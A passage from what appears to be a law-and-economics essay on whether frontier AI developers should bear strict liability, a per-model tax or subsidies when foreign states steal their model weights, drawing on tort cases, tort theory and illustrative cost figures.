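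In the example, the tax does not have to be precise. Any tax between $0.9 billion and $2.9 billion leads the developer to drop the third model and keep the second. If the harm is $100 billion, the regulator can estimate the chance of theft at anywhere from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent and still get the right result.

If the regulator made a larger mistake and put the chance at 0.5 per cent, it would charge $0.5 billion, and the developer would keep the third model. The developer would also keep it under strict liability alone, because a developer with $30 billion expects to pay only $0.6 billion. Shavell's 1984 work gives a reason to use both the charge and strict liability, since each can partly offset the other's weakness. Together they would cost the developer $1.1 billion per model, and it would drop the third.

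## Lost benefits and rivals abroad

Dropping the third model is the right outcome only if nobody except the developer gains from the model, and often other people do. If a customer uses a model to find a flaw in common software and the software's maker repairs it, everyone who runs that software is safer, though most of them have paid the developer nothing. Economists call this an external benefit. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's announcement that one of its recent models had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser.

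### When the developer pays for the harm but not the good

Suppose the third model gives other people $1.5 billion of benefit on top of the $1 billion it earns. It is then worth $2.5 billion and costs $2.1 billion in security and expected harm, so society would be $0.4 billion better off if the developer kept it. Under strict liability the developer won't keep it, because it would earn only $1 billion and pay the full $2.1 billion. Under negligence the developer pays only for security, so it keeps the model. The total for society is $5.2 billion under negligence and $4.8 billion under strict liability, which reverses the original ranking.

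Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability, especially for a technology with as many uses as the internet. An English court took the opposite view in *Powell v. Fall* in 1880, holding that the owner of a dangerous machine should not use it if it does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan replies that the court's reasoning depends on markets working much better than they do. Liability has probably driven out some products, such as vaccines, that were worth more to the public than to their makers.

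In *Duty in Tort Law* (2006), Hylton chooses between strict liability and negligence by comparing an activity's harm to others with its benefit to them. The usual economic argument for strict liability is that care cannot remove the risk. Hylton objects that care never removes all risk, so the argument would justify strict liability for almost everything. He favours strict liability if the harm is much larger than the benefit, and negligence if the two are roughly equal, because they then cancel out and people choose about the right amount of the activity without being charged for the harm.

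Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, gives the example of a lion kept in a backyard. The lion endangers the neighbours and gives them little in return, so the law makes its owner strictly liable, even if the cage is impenetrable. Some courts apply only negligence to zoos, because the public benefits so much from them. In Hylton's theory, the choice between strict liability and negligence also depends on whether people expose one another to similar risks. Developers and hospital patients do not, so for stolen models the comparison of harm and benefit matters most.

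In the example, the third model is worth holding if it gives others more than $1.1 billion of benefit, which is the $2 billion of expected harm minus the developer's $0.9 billion profit after security costs.

But benefits, like harm, should be corrected for what other models would have done anyway. If another model would have found the same software flaws a month later, the third model's benefit is that they are repaired a month earlier. The charge is most likely to remove models that do much the same job as better ones, and these probably add little for anyone.

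Negligence can also lead to too little activity, for a different reason. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the example of a factory that could prevent all its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. At low output it earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm, so a court would not require the taller smokestack. At high output it earns $1,100 and does $130 of harm, so a court would require it. The factory stays small because it keeps $1,000 at low output but only $980 at high output after paying for the smokestack. High output with the smokestack is better for society, since it is worth $980 and low output is worth only $890 after the harm. A strictly liable factory would choose high output because it would have to pay for the harm at low output.

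A developer might likewise avoid adding a model if doing so would lead a court to require an expensive secure building. This could happen when the building would protect against criminals, but not when the threat is a state attacker that no affordable security can stop, because a court would not require security that was not worth its cost.

### Subsidising the benefit

Shavell would keep strict liability and pay for the external benefit separately. Suppose a blasting project does $5,000 of harm and gives the community $1,000 of benefit, perhaps by creating jobs. The blasting firm should face a net charge of $4,000, which strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy achieves. Strict liability alone charges the firm $5,000, which leads to too little blasting, while negligence charges a careful firm nothing, which leads to too much.

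The same combination works for the third model.

| Benefit to others | Gain to society from holding the third model | Negligence | Strict liability | Strict liability and an equal subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.1bn | Held | Dropped | Dropped |
| $0.5bn | −$0.6bn | Held | Dropped | Dropped |
| $1.5bn | $0.4bn | Held | Dropped | Held |

Weil gives the same reply for AI and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. Congress has already set aside billions of dollars for such subsidies, and he argues that letting developers escape the cost of their risks as well would be a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". He also expects developers would still have strong incentives to invest if they bore all the risks. That is probably true for a developer's best model, but not for one that is barely worth holding.

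Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be precise enough. For example, if a developer must pay whenever someone harms themselves using a model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine, it will train the model to refuse such questions too often. A grant would not change this, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. The government would have to pay for particular kinds of answer in particular circumstances. Ramakrishnan thinks that Congress is unlikely to set up such a scheme and that running it would take a great deal of expertise.

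Neither he nor Weil was writing mainly about theft. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weil said that developers should not always be liable when people misuse their systems. But his reply works better for theft than for most misuse, because the charge for theft is for holding the model, not for the answers it gives. A subsidy for holding the model therefore corrects the same decision that the charge affects.

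The subsidy does not have to be exact either. In the example, any payment above $1.1 billion leads the developer to keep the third model, so officials need only judge whether the benefit to others exceeds that figure. If a legislature is writing the rule, Shavell and Weil have the stronger case.

Ramakrishnan's objection still applies to decisions about what a model can do. Suppose, as before, that removing a dangerous ability, such as hacking, from a model prevents $1.2 billion of expected harm. If the developer lost $0.2 billion in sales and defenders lost $1.5 billion because more flaws went unrepaired, society would be $0.5 billion worse off. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would still remove the ability, and a subsidy for each model would not change that decision. The government could instead pay a prize for each serious flaw that a developer's model finds and the developer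 reports, which is much simpler than paying for individual answers.

A court that adopts strict liability cannot create a subsidy to go with it. Shavell acknowledges that without a subsidy, either strict liability or negligence could be the better rule, depending on the size of the harm and the benefit. A judge who believed that frontier models produced large benefits their developers were not paid for would therefore have a reason to stay with negligence until the legislature acted.

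A developer that cannot pay for all the harm already receives something like a subsidy, whether or not its model benefits anyone else.

### When someone else builds the model

If the developer drops its third model, a competitor may build one like it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem with an economic model of three racing companies. In the model, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule limiting their research, they would take 69 months. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than the common rule would.

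Liability has an advantage here over a voluntary promise because it applies to every developer in the country. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls in September 2026, but it does not limit the pace of development, and Gan expects it not to slow the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that can race or pause, concludes that a slowdown would be easier to sustain if firms bore the losses a disaster imposed on society. Strict liability would make them bear more of those losses.

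Liability would not remove the prize for winning, however. Gan estimates that competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, or 44 per cent if the technology is less dangerous. The other cause is that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. These figures come from an invented scenario about losing control of AI, so they are a poor guide to how much liability for theft would slow companies down.

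A national rule does not bind developers abroad. Weil concedes that liability alone cannot stop companies from moving to escape it. He suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is practical. Such a treaty would do little about theft while China's leading developers publish their weights. An American developer that moved only its data centres might gain little, because its headquarters and other assets would still be within reach of American courts.

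Foreign developers could also take over the customers even if no one moved abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could afford a frontier model, but a single careless one could undo the benefit of restraint elsewhere. If a state had a 4 per cent chance of stealing the replacement model, twice the original figure, the expected harm would be $4 billion. Total risk would then rise if foreign developers replaced more than half of the models dropped at home.

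### The rival's own programme

A state that cannot steal a model can keep building its own. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, warn that it could cost the country ground to its competitors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the worry into a formula, in which a country's security is

U = m − ψr.

Here m is the capability of a country's AI, r is the capability of its rival's, and ψ is a positive number for how much the rivalry matters. If only one country slows down, its m grows more slowly while r grows as before, so it is less secure than it would have been.

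The charge may not slow the leading country much. In the example, the developer drops its weakest model and keeps its best, on which the country's lead mostly depends. But the developer expects to pay $4 billion in damages on the two models it keeps, money it might have spent on chips. The charge is also highest for new, unreleased models, which developers use to build the next generation.

Even a small reduction in the lead could matter. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models attackers and defenders who use AI to find software flaws, and finds that protection depends on the gap between their AI systems rather than on how capable both are. A temporary lead for defenders improves welfare in the paper's model, though the paper relies on a panel of language models to estimate AI capability.

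Suppose each month of lead lets defenders prevent $5 billion of harm that a rival state would otherwise do with its own AI. Dropping the third model prevents $2 billion of expected harm from theft, but total harm would rise if dropping it shortened the lead by more than about 12 days. The limit is so short because the theft has only a 2 per cent chance, whereas this example treats the state's own programme as certain.

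| After the developer drops the third model | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|
| Nobody replaces it | −$2bn |
| A competitor holds a similar model with the same security | None |
| A foreign developer holds a similar model with twice the chance of theft | $2bn |
| Nobody replaces it, but the country's lead shrinks by a month | $3bn |

A lead may last longer than these figures suggest, because a country that is behind learns from the one ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a follower six months behind that gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less and less to copy and would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. But with as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

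Gan also finds that some domestic limits on AI development reduce the leader's risk but raise the world's. This happens because they slow the leader late in the race, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. The risk Gan considers is again loss of control, and the numbers are illustrative, but a liability charge that rose steeply for the most advanced models might also slow the leader at the worst point.

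### Whether theft makes racing pointless

A lead in AI is worth less if a rival can steal the models behind it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if espionage is possible, America's adversaries may keep pace with an American project to build superintelligence. Racing would then give the United States a smaller lead than supporters expect. A theft could also speed up the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a scenario called AI 2027, in which a foreign power obtains the weights of an American model, followed by a sprint to copy and scale it.

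If theft can destroy a lead, a developer that makes its best model harder to steal also protects the country's lead. How much this is worth depends on how likely theft is. Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, and the developer cuts the chance of theft from 2 per cent to 1 per cent by closing two of its four sites. On average this saves 1 per cent of six months, or less than two days. If closing the sites slowed the developer's research by a week, the country would probably lose more of its lead than it saved. If the chance of theft were 50 per cent and closing the sites halved it, the saving would be about six weeks. The argument that theft makes racing pointless therefore holds only if the chance of theft is much higher than 2 per cent.

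Slowing down also has benefits unrelated to theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people are more likely to lose control of AI when they develop it quickly and with less caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If either is right, slowing development could be worthwhile even if it prevented few thefts. But liability for theft would be an indirect way to do it, because a developer with excellent security would owe little and could race as fast as before.

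### Giving a state less to steal

The chance of theft also depends on what the state expects to gain. Suppose a major operation would cost a state the equivalent of $1 billion, including the value of the secret software flaws it might expose, and had a 40 per cent chance of success. The operation would be worthwhile only if the stolen model were worth more than $2.5 billion to the state.

The state would attack if the developer's best model were worth $4 billion to it, but not if the developer reduced that value to $2 billion by leaving out enough of the abilities useful for weapons and hacking. The chance of theft would fall even though the model was no better protected, and a strictly liable developer would expect to pay less in damages. Deleting the third model would probably not have this effect, because the state mainly wants the best one.

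A leader that guards its secrets well and pulls further ahead gives its rival a stronger reason to steal, because the rival has more to gain. The size of the lead also affects whether the two countries could agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. In the paper's model, the trailing country becomes desperate when both countries are confident that superintelligence is possible and care too little about a catastrophe. A desperate state might well accept more risk to steal an AI model.

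One developer's restraint protects much less if others hold similar models, because the state can attack a competitor whose model is still worth $4 billion to it. A national liability rule gives all domestic developers a reason to make their models less useful to a thief. That reason is weaker for developers with few assets, and the rule may give foreign developers no reason at all.

Similar models may appear quickly. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 interview in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company's powerful new hacking model was "not a special model". Clark expected other companies to match it soon, and Chinese developers to publish equivalents within a year and a half.

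Once anyone can download an equivalent model, a state has almost no reason to steal the original. One developer's restraint is therefore least useful when several companies hold similar models privately and nobody has published one. That period is short if published models are only a few months behind, but it begins again with each new generation.

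## Whether it is fair to make the victim of a theft pay

A developer could accept the economic argument for the charge and still object that it is unfair. The developer took every precaution worth taking, a foreign state robbed it anyway, and now it has to pay for an attack it never wanted. If a thief steals a locked car and runs someone over, most people would not make the car's owner pay.

### The developer's complaint

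The state's officers chose to steal the model and to attack hospitals with it, and the developer made neither choice. Ramakrishnan counts theft by hostile states among the risks of misuse that developers create, but he is describing developers that fail to protect their weights. A developer that guarded them as well as anyone could has not failed in that way.

Liability without fault troubles many legal scholars because it takes money from people who acted reasonably. Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, writes that people who think tort law exists to do justice cannot easily explain such a rule. Most of them have left the subject to economists. Simons (2009) notes that even the Third Restatement admits that no single theory accounts for strict liability.

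The developer can add that defence against foreign states is the government's job. If an invading army seized a car factory and built tanks in it, few people would make the factory's owner pay for the damage the tanks did.

These are good reasons to feel sorry for the developer, but if it doesn't pay for the harm, the patients and others whom the state attacked will bear the loss. They are innocent too, had no say in whether anyone built the model, and earned nothing from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* (2003) describes an injured person who cannot recover damages from a careful defendant as facing a strict liability of her own, because she bears the loss whether or not anyone was at fault. In that case, an innocent party bears the loss under either negligence or strict liability.

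### Paying without being blamed

Part of the complaint is that liability looks like blame. Criminal conviction brings punishment, so convicting a blameless person is disturbing, but a tort judgment normally orders only compensation. Even negligence does not require blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. A driver who cannot meet the standard of a reasonable person must pay for the resulting injuries, even if that inability is nobody's fault.

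The Encyclopedia explains strict liability with an example: if I make a mess on my land, I may not move it onto yours and leave you to clean it up, however hard I tried not to make it. The example fits a stolen model imperfectly, because the state moved the model, not the developer.

Making a careful developer pay compensation is easier to defend than multiplying its damages to cover untraced thefts, some of which may have happened to other companies. The sums could balance out over a very long time, but thefts are so rare that one unlucky developer might pay for all of them. A tax on each model avoids this unfairness and doesn't suggest that the developer did anything wrong.

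Tilley tries to justify strict liability by identifying a wrong behind it. She argues that people owe one another human attention, and that someone who hands a task to dynamite or an algorithm withholds that attention, because neither can notice a bystander and stop. This argument might cover a developer whose own AI agent injures somebody, but it doesn't cover theft, because the developer gave the stolen copy no task, and the people who did could have stopped.

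### Risks that run one way

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, offers a way to choose between two innocent parties. He argues that people should recover for an injury if it came from a "nonreciprocal" risk, one that is greater than any risk they imposed in return and different in kind. People in their homes pose no danger to an aircraft overhead, so its owner should pay if it crashes on them, even if nobody flew it badly. Two aircraft in the same sky endanger each other about equally, so after a collision an owner must show that the other was negligent in order to recover.

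A hospital patient easily passes this test because the patient doesn't expose the developer to a comparable danger. Another frontier developer might not pass, because each company holds a model that a thief could use against the other, which makes them more like the two aircraft.

Unlike the economic argument, Fletcher's principle does not depend on how useful the risky activity is. In the example of three models, the $4 billion that a strictly liable developer expects to pay for the two it keeps prevents no harm. If deterrence were the only goal, the law could leave those losses with the victims. Fletcher would still compensate them, because other people's gains from a risk do not make it the victims' to bear. Fairness therefore has to justify most of what a developer would actually pay.

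Fletcher also asks whether the defendant has an excuse, such as being unable to know of the danger. Fletcher (1986) later reduced the theory to two conditions, a nonreciprocal risk and no excuse for imposing it. A frontier developer cannot claim ignorance of state theft. It could say that the state overpowered it, but that excuses losing the model, not the earlier decision to hold a model that a state could take.

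Fletcher's main examples involve aircraft, animals, water and storms, and nobody in them intends the harm. One could therefore argue that the state, rather than the developer, imposes the risk on the patient. I find this less convincing when the thief is a known threat. Someone who keeps a tiger on a street where a vandal is known to open cages exposes the neighbours to a risk they don't impose in return, even though the vandal is far more to blame.

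### Paying because the model pays

Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, starts from benefit instead of risk, arguing that those who profit from an activity should pay for the accidents characteristic of it. He draws partly on a 1968 ruling by Judge Henry Friendly, who held the US government liable after a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened valves and flooded a drydock. Friendly wrote that a business "cannot justly disclaim responsibility" for the kinds of accidents its activities tend to produce.

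Theft is a characteristic risk of holding frontier models, because their value attracts thieves. But unlike the sailor, who worked for the defendant, a foreign spy does not work for the developer. If the state bribed one of the developer's employees to copy the weights, the case would look much like Friendly's. If it broke in from abroad through a flaw in another company's software, the connection to the developer would be weaker.

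Keating's argument also depends on the business being able to spread the cost among those who benefit. A developer with 100 million paying customers could cover a model's $2 billion of expected harm by charging each customer $20 more. After a theft, it would need $1,000 from each customer to raise $100 billion, and they would leave for a competitor. The developer can therefore spread the cost among its customers only if someone collects the money in advance, through insurance or a tax. If the developer uses the model only for its own research, it has no customers to charge for it, so its investors would have to pay.

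Other scholars object that spreading losses is a job for taxation, not for a dispute between two parties. Fletcher argues that liability should depend on what people did, not on who they are. Keating agrees, and replies that a business pays because it created the risk for its own gain. Keating (2000) goes further in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, arguing that justice in accident law is largely about dividing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. The objection has some force here, since victims would sue the developer mainly because they could not sue the state. But the developer's connection to the model still matters, because victims could not sue an equally rich company that had nothing to do with it.

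The rule in *Powell v. Fall*, that the owner of a profitable machine should pay for the damage it does, is a harsher form of Keating's idea. Sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road burned a haystack. The engine met the legal requirements for its construction and was within the speed limit, and its crew had been careful. The Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld the owner's liability in 1880. The farmer had no share in what the engine earned, just as a patient has no share in a developer's income. By this rule the developer should give up the third model, which earns less than it costs. The comparison is weakest on causation, because the engine threw the sparks itself, whereas a stolen model does its damage because someone directs it at a victim.

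The legal philosopher Tony Honoré's 1988 article *Responsibility and Luck* defends strict liability by comparing acting to placing a bet. People take the credit when their choices turn out well, even if luck helped, so he argues that they should also answer for bad results, and that the law may fairly hold them to this when their activity carries a special risk. A developer does take such credit, and would advertise it if a customer used its model to find a cure. But a customer pays for access and has the developer's permission, unlike a thief, so Honoré's argument supports liability for what customers do more strongly than liability for what thieves do. It still gives some support to liability for theft, because the developer made the bet knowing that theft was one of the ways to lose it.

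### Knowing the risk and going ahead

Frontier developers have warned the public about their own technology. Weil points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic has also said that no frontier developer can yet keep out the most capable states.

A developer that warns that no security can stop a state attacker, then trains its next model anyway, has accepted the risk to its own investment. It cannot accept the risk to hospital patients on their behalf. Having given the warning, it cannot plead ignorance, but it should not be more liable than a competitor that kept quiet, or developers would learn to keep quiet. A court could avoid this by asking what any frontier developer ought to have known. The public did not accept the risk by hearing the warning either,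 since a patient cannot choose a hospital that a foreign state is unable to attack.

Developers often reply that if they stopped, less careful companies or hostile countries would take the lead. That may justify holding the model, but someone with a good reason to impose a risk may still have to pay for the harm. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, a 1910 Minnesota case that Fletcher discusses, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm because leaving would have been foolhardy, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that he was right to stay, but made the ship's owner pay.

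The owner in that case, however, was saving his own ship. A developer that says it is protecting the country claims to be acting for everyone, and if the claim is true, everyone should help to pay. Keating's principle suggests that the public's share of the expected harm should match its share of the benefit. Suppose again that the third model earns $1 billion and gives other people a further $1.5 billion of benefit. The public gets 60 per cent of the total, so it should bear 60 per cent of the $2 billion expected harm, or $1.2 billion. The developer bears the other $0.8 billion and spends $0.1 billion on security. It still makes $0.1 billion, so it keeps the model, which is the right result for society.

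If the benefit to others were only $0.5 billion, the developer's share would be two-thirds, or about $1.3 billion. It would drop the model, which would again be right for society. A division that looks fair therefore leads to roughly the right number of models. Like a subsidy, it requires an estimate of the benefit to others. Taxpayers must also fund the public's share, because cutting the victims' damages by 60 per cent instead would charge people who may have gained nothing from the model.

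### What the bill can deter

Making the developer liable does not make theft less attractive to the state, which pays none of the damages. Liability can deter theft only by changing the developer's choices, such as how many models it holds. Economists have studied a similar problem with burglary, where householders' precautions affect their neighbours.

*Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) compares precautions a burglar can see with ones he can't. Iron bars on a window slow him down, so he takes less, and they may also send him to another house. A safe doesn't send him elsewhere, because he can't see it from the street. But if everyone buys a safe, burglary pays less and burglars attempt it less often. A household deciding alone doesn't count this wider benefit, so households buy fewer safes than they would if they decided together. They may buy too many bars or too few,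 because bars protect a household partly by sending the burglar to a neighbour.

Shavell counts stolen property as a transfer, since a television works as well for the burglar as for its owner. Model weights are different because the thief uses them to hurt other people, so preventing the theft is worth much more to society than in his analysis. His distinction between visible and hidden precautions still applies. A state may respond to one developer's visibly excellent security by attacking a competitor, whereas hidden alarms at several developers make every developer safer because the state cannot tell which ones have them.

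Diverting a thief to another victim can also reduce the total harm. Mikos (2006), in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, argues that the people who would suffer most from a crime tend to protect themselves most, which shifts crime to people who would suffer less. If a state had a 2 per cent chance of stealing a model that could do $100 billion of harm, and switched to one that could do $40 billion with the same chance of success, expected harm would fall by $1.2 billion. Liability encourages this shift because the developer of the more dangerous model would have to pay more if it were stolen, and so has more reason to protect it. However, Mikos assumes that a criminal gains nothing extra from the more vulnerable victim. A state may want the more dangerous model because it is dangerous, which would make the state harder to divert.

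The law can influence victims of ordinary crime by changing how it treats the criminal. Ben-Shahar and Harel (1995), in *Blaming the Victim*, suggest a lighter sentence when the victim was careless, so that people take precautions to keep the law's full protection. Hylton (1996), in *Optimal Law Enforcement and Victim Precaution*, finds that once victims' precautions are taken into account, the best penalty for an intentional offence is less than the victim's harm plus the cost of enforcement. Neither approach works against a state that expects no penalty, so the law can act only on the developer. Harel (1993), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Criminal Law*, argues that ignoring a careless victim's conduct is unfair as well as inefficient, which supports making careless developers pay but not careful ones.

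Terrorism is a closer parallel, because courts usually cannot reach the attackers and bystanders suffer along with the target. *Optimal Liability for Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Talley, 2006) models a group that chooses which buildings to attack and prefers crowded ones. A building's owner who ignores visitors' injuries may spend too little on protection, so the owner should pay for those injuries. But visitors also attract attacks, and promising them compensation would bring more visitors. The best rule in the model therefore makes the owner pay, for example through a fine, without giving the money to the visitors.

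The reason for withholding compensation from those harmed mostly doesn't apply to stolen models. Patients don't make a developer's data centre more attractive to thieves, so paying them doesn't make theft more likely. A hospital that expects compensation may still neglect its own defences, but a court can reduce its award if it does.

Lakdawalla and Talley also find that the owners of buildings that escaped attack may owe money to the owner of the one that was attacked, because their protection sent the attackers there. The closest existing law concerns flood barriers. Some American states let a landowner turn water onto the neighbours' land, while others make the landowner pay for the damage. Charging a developer for being too secure would be a mistake when the public wants every developer to be more secure. Lakdawalla and Talley conclude that such lawsuits are impractical, and recommend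 a shared public insurance pool for possible targets, with direct compensation for victims.

### Dividing the bill

The developer's point about national defence is a good argument for making the government pay some of the damages, since only the government can expel spies or threaten another state with retaliation. If the government paid half the damages in the example, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion per model. Including security, the third model would cost the developer $1.1 billion and earn $1 billion, so the developer would still drop it. Liability would still limit how many models the developer holds as long as its share of the damages is above 45 per cent and it can pay that share.

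It is less clear that paying half would make the government more vigilant. Weil expects officials to respond more to political pressure than to costs, and Lakdawalla and Talley cite an article on terrorism by Levmore and Logue that reaches a similar conclusion. The better reason for the government to pay a share is that this spreads part of the loss over everyone the government was supposed to protect.

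A public compensation fund could pay victims without a long lawsuit about who stole what. Its effect on developers depends on who finances it. If the money comes from general taxation, a careful developer pays nothing and holds all three models, as it does under negligence. If each developer pays the fund $2 billion for every model it holds, developers again have a reason to hold fewer models. The pool that Lakdawalla and Talley describe takes deposits from every possible target and refunds them if no attack happens, so money is at least available for victims. The deposits would have to be very large to change how many models a developer holds. A developer that stood to lose a $20 billion deposit would count that risk as a cost of $0.4 billion per model and would still keep the third model.

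Developers would probably prefer a compliance defence, under which a company that meets a government-approved security standard owes nothing. This would remove any financial incentive that liability gives developers to hold fewer models, even though it seems fair to excuse a company that did what the government asked. The developer would meet the standard, hold all three models and leave the victims with the losses.

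| Arrangement | Developer's expected payment per model | Third model | Total for society | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays everything | $2bn | Dropped | $4.8bn | Developer |
| Developer and government pay half each | $1bn | Dropped | $4.8bn | Developer and taxpayers |
| Fund financed by general taxes | Nothing | Held | $3.7bn | Taxpayers |
| Fund financed by $2bn per model | $2bn | Dropped | $4.8bn | Developers |
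| Compliance defence | Nothing | Held | $3.7bn | Victims |

British railways show how such a defence can develop. *Railway Sparks* (Wilde 2019) traces more than a century of fires that steam locomotives started beside the tracks. At first, liability cost the railways money. In 1836 the engineer George Stephenson told a House of Lords committee that a railway had posted men along its line during a dry summer, that a farmhouse burned anyway, and that he had to pay part of the damages as a shareholder. By the end of the 1860s the courts seemed to have settled on strict liability, but almost at once they also held that a company running trains under powers granted by Parliament was liable for sparks only if it had been negligent.

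The courts then came to expect less care as well. They had once required railway companies to use devices that caught the sparks, but the companies gradually persuaded them that a company could be careful without one. Parliament, where the railways had many supporters, passed an act in 1905 that gave farmers only limited compensation for burned crops. The problem of sparks was still unsolved when British Rail ran its last main-line steam service in 1968. Better technology might not have solved it, but the companies had little reason to find out. The owner of the traction engine in *Powell v. Fall* had also obeyed the law, but he lost because the statutes governing his engine did not exempt him from liability.

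A legislature that wants to reward compliance could make the defence partial. Suppose a developer that met the standard paid half the damages and the government paid the rest. Compliance would save the developer $1 billion per model in expected damages, so the developer would meet any standard that cost less. It would still drop the third model, and the victims would receive full compensation.
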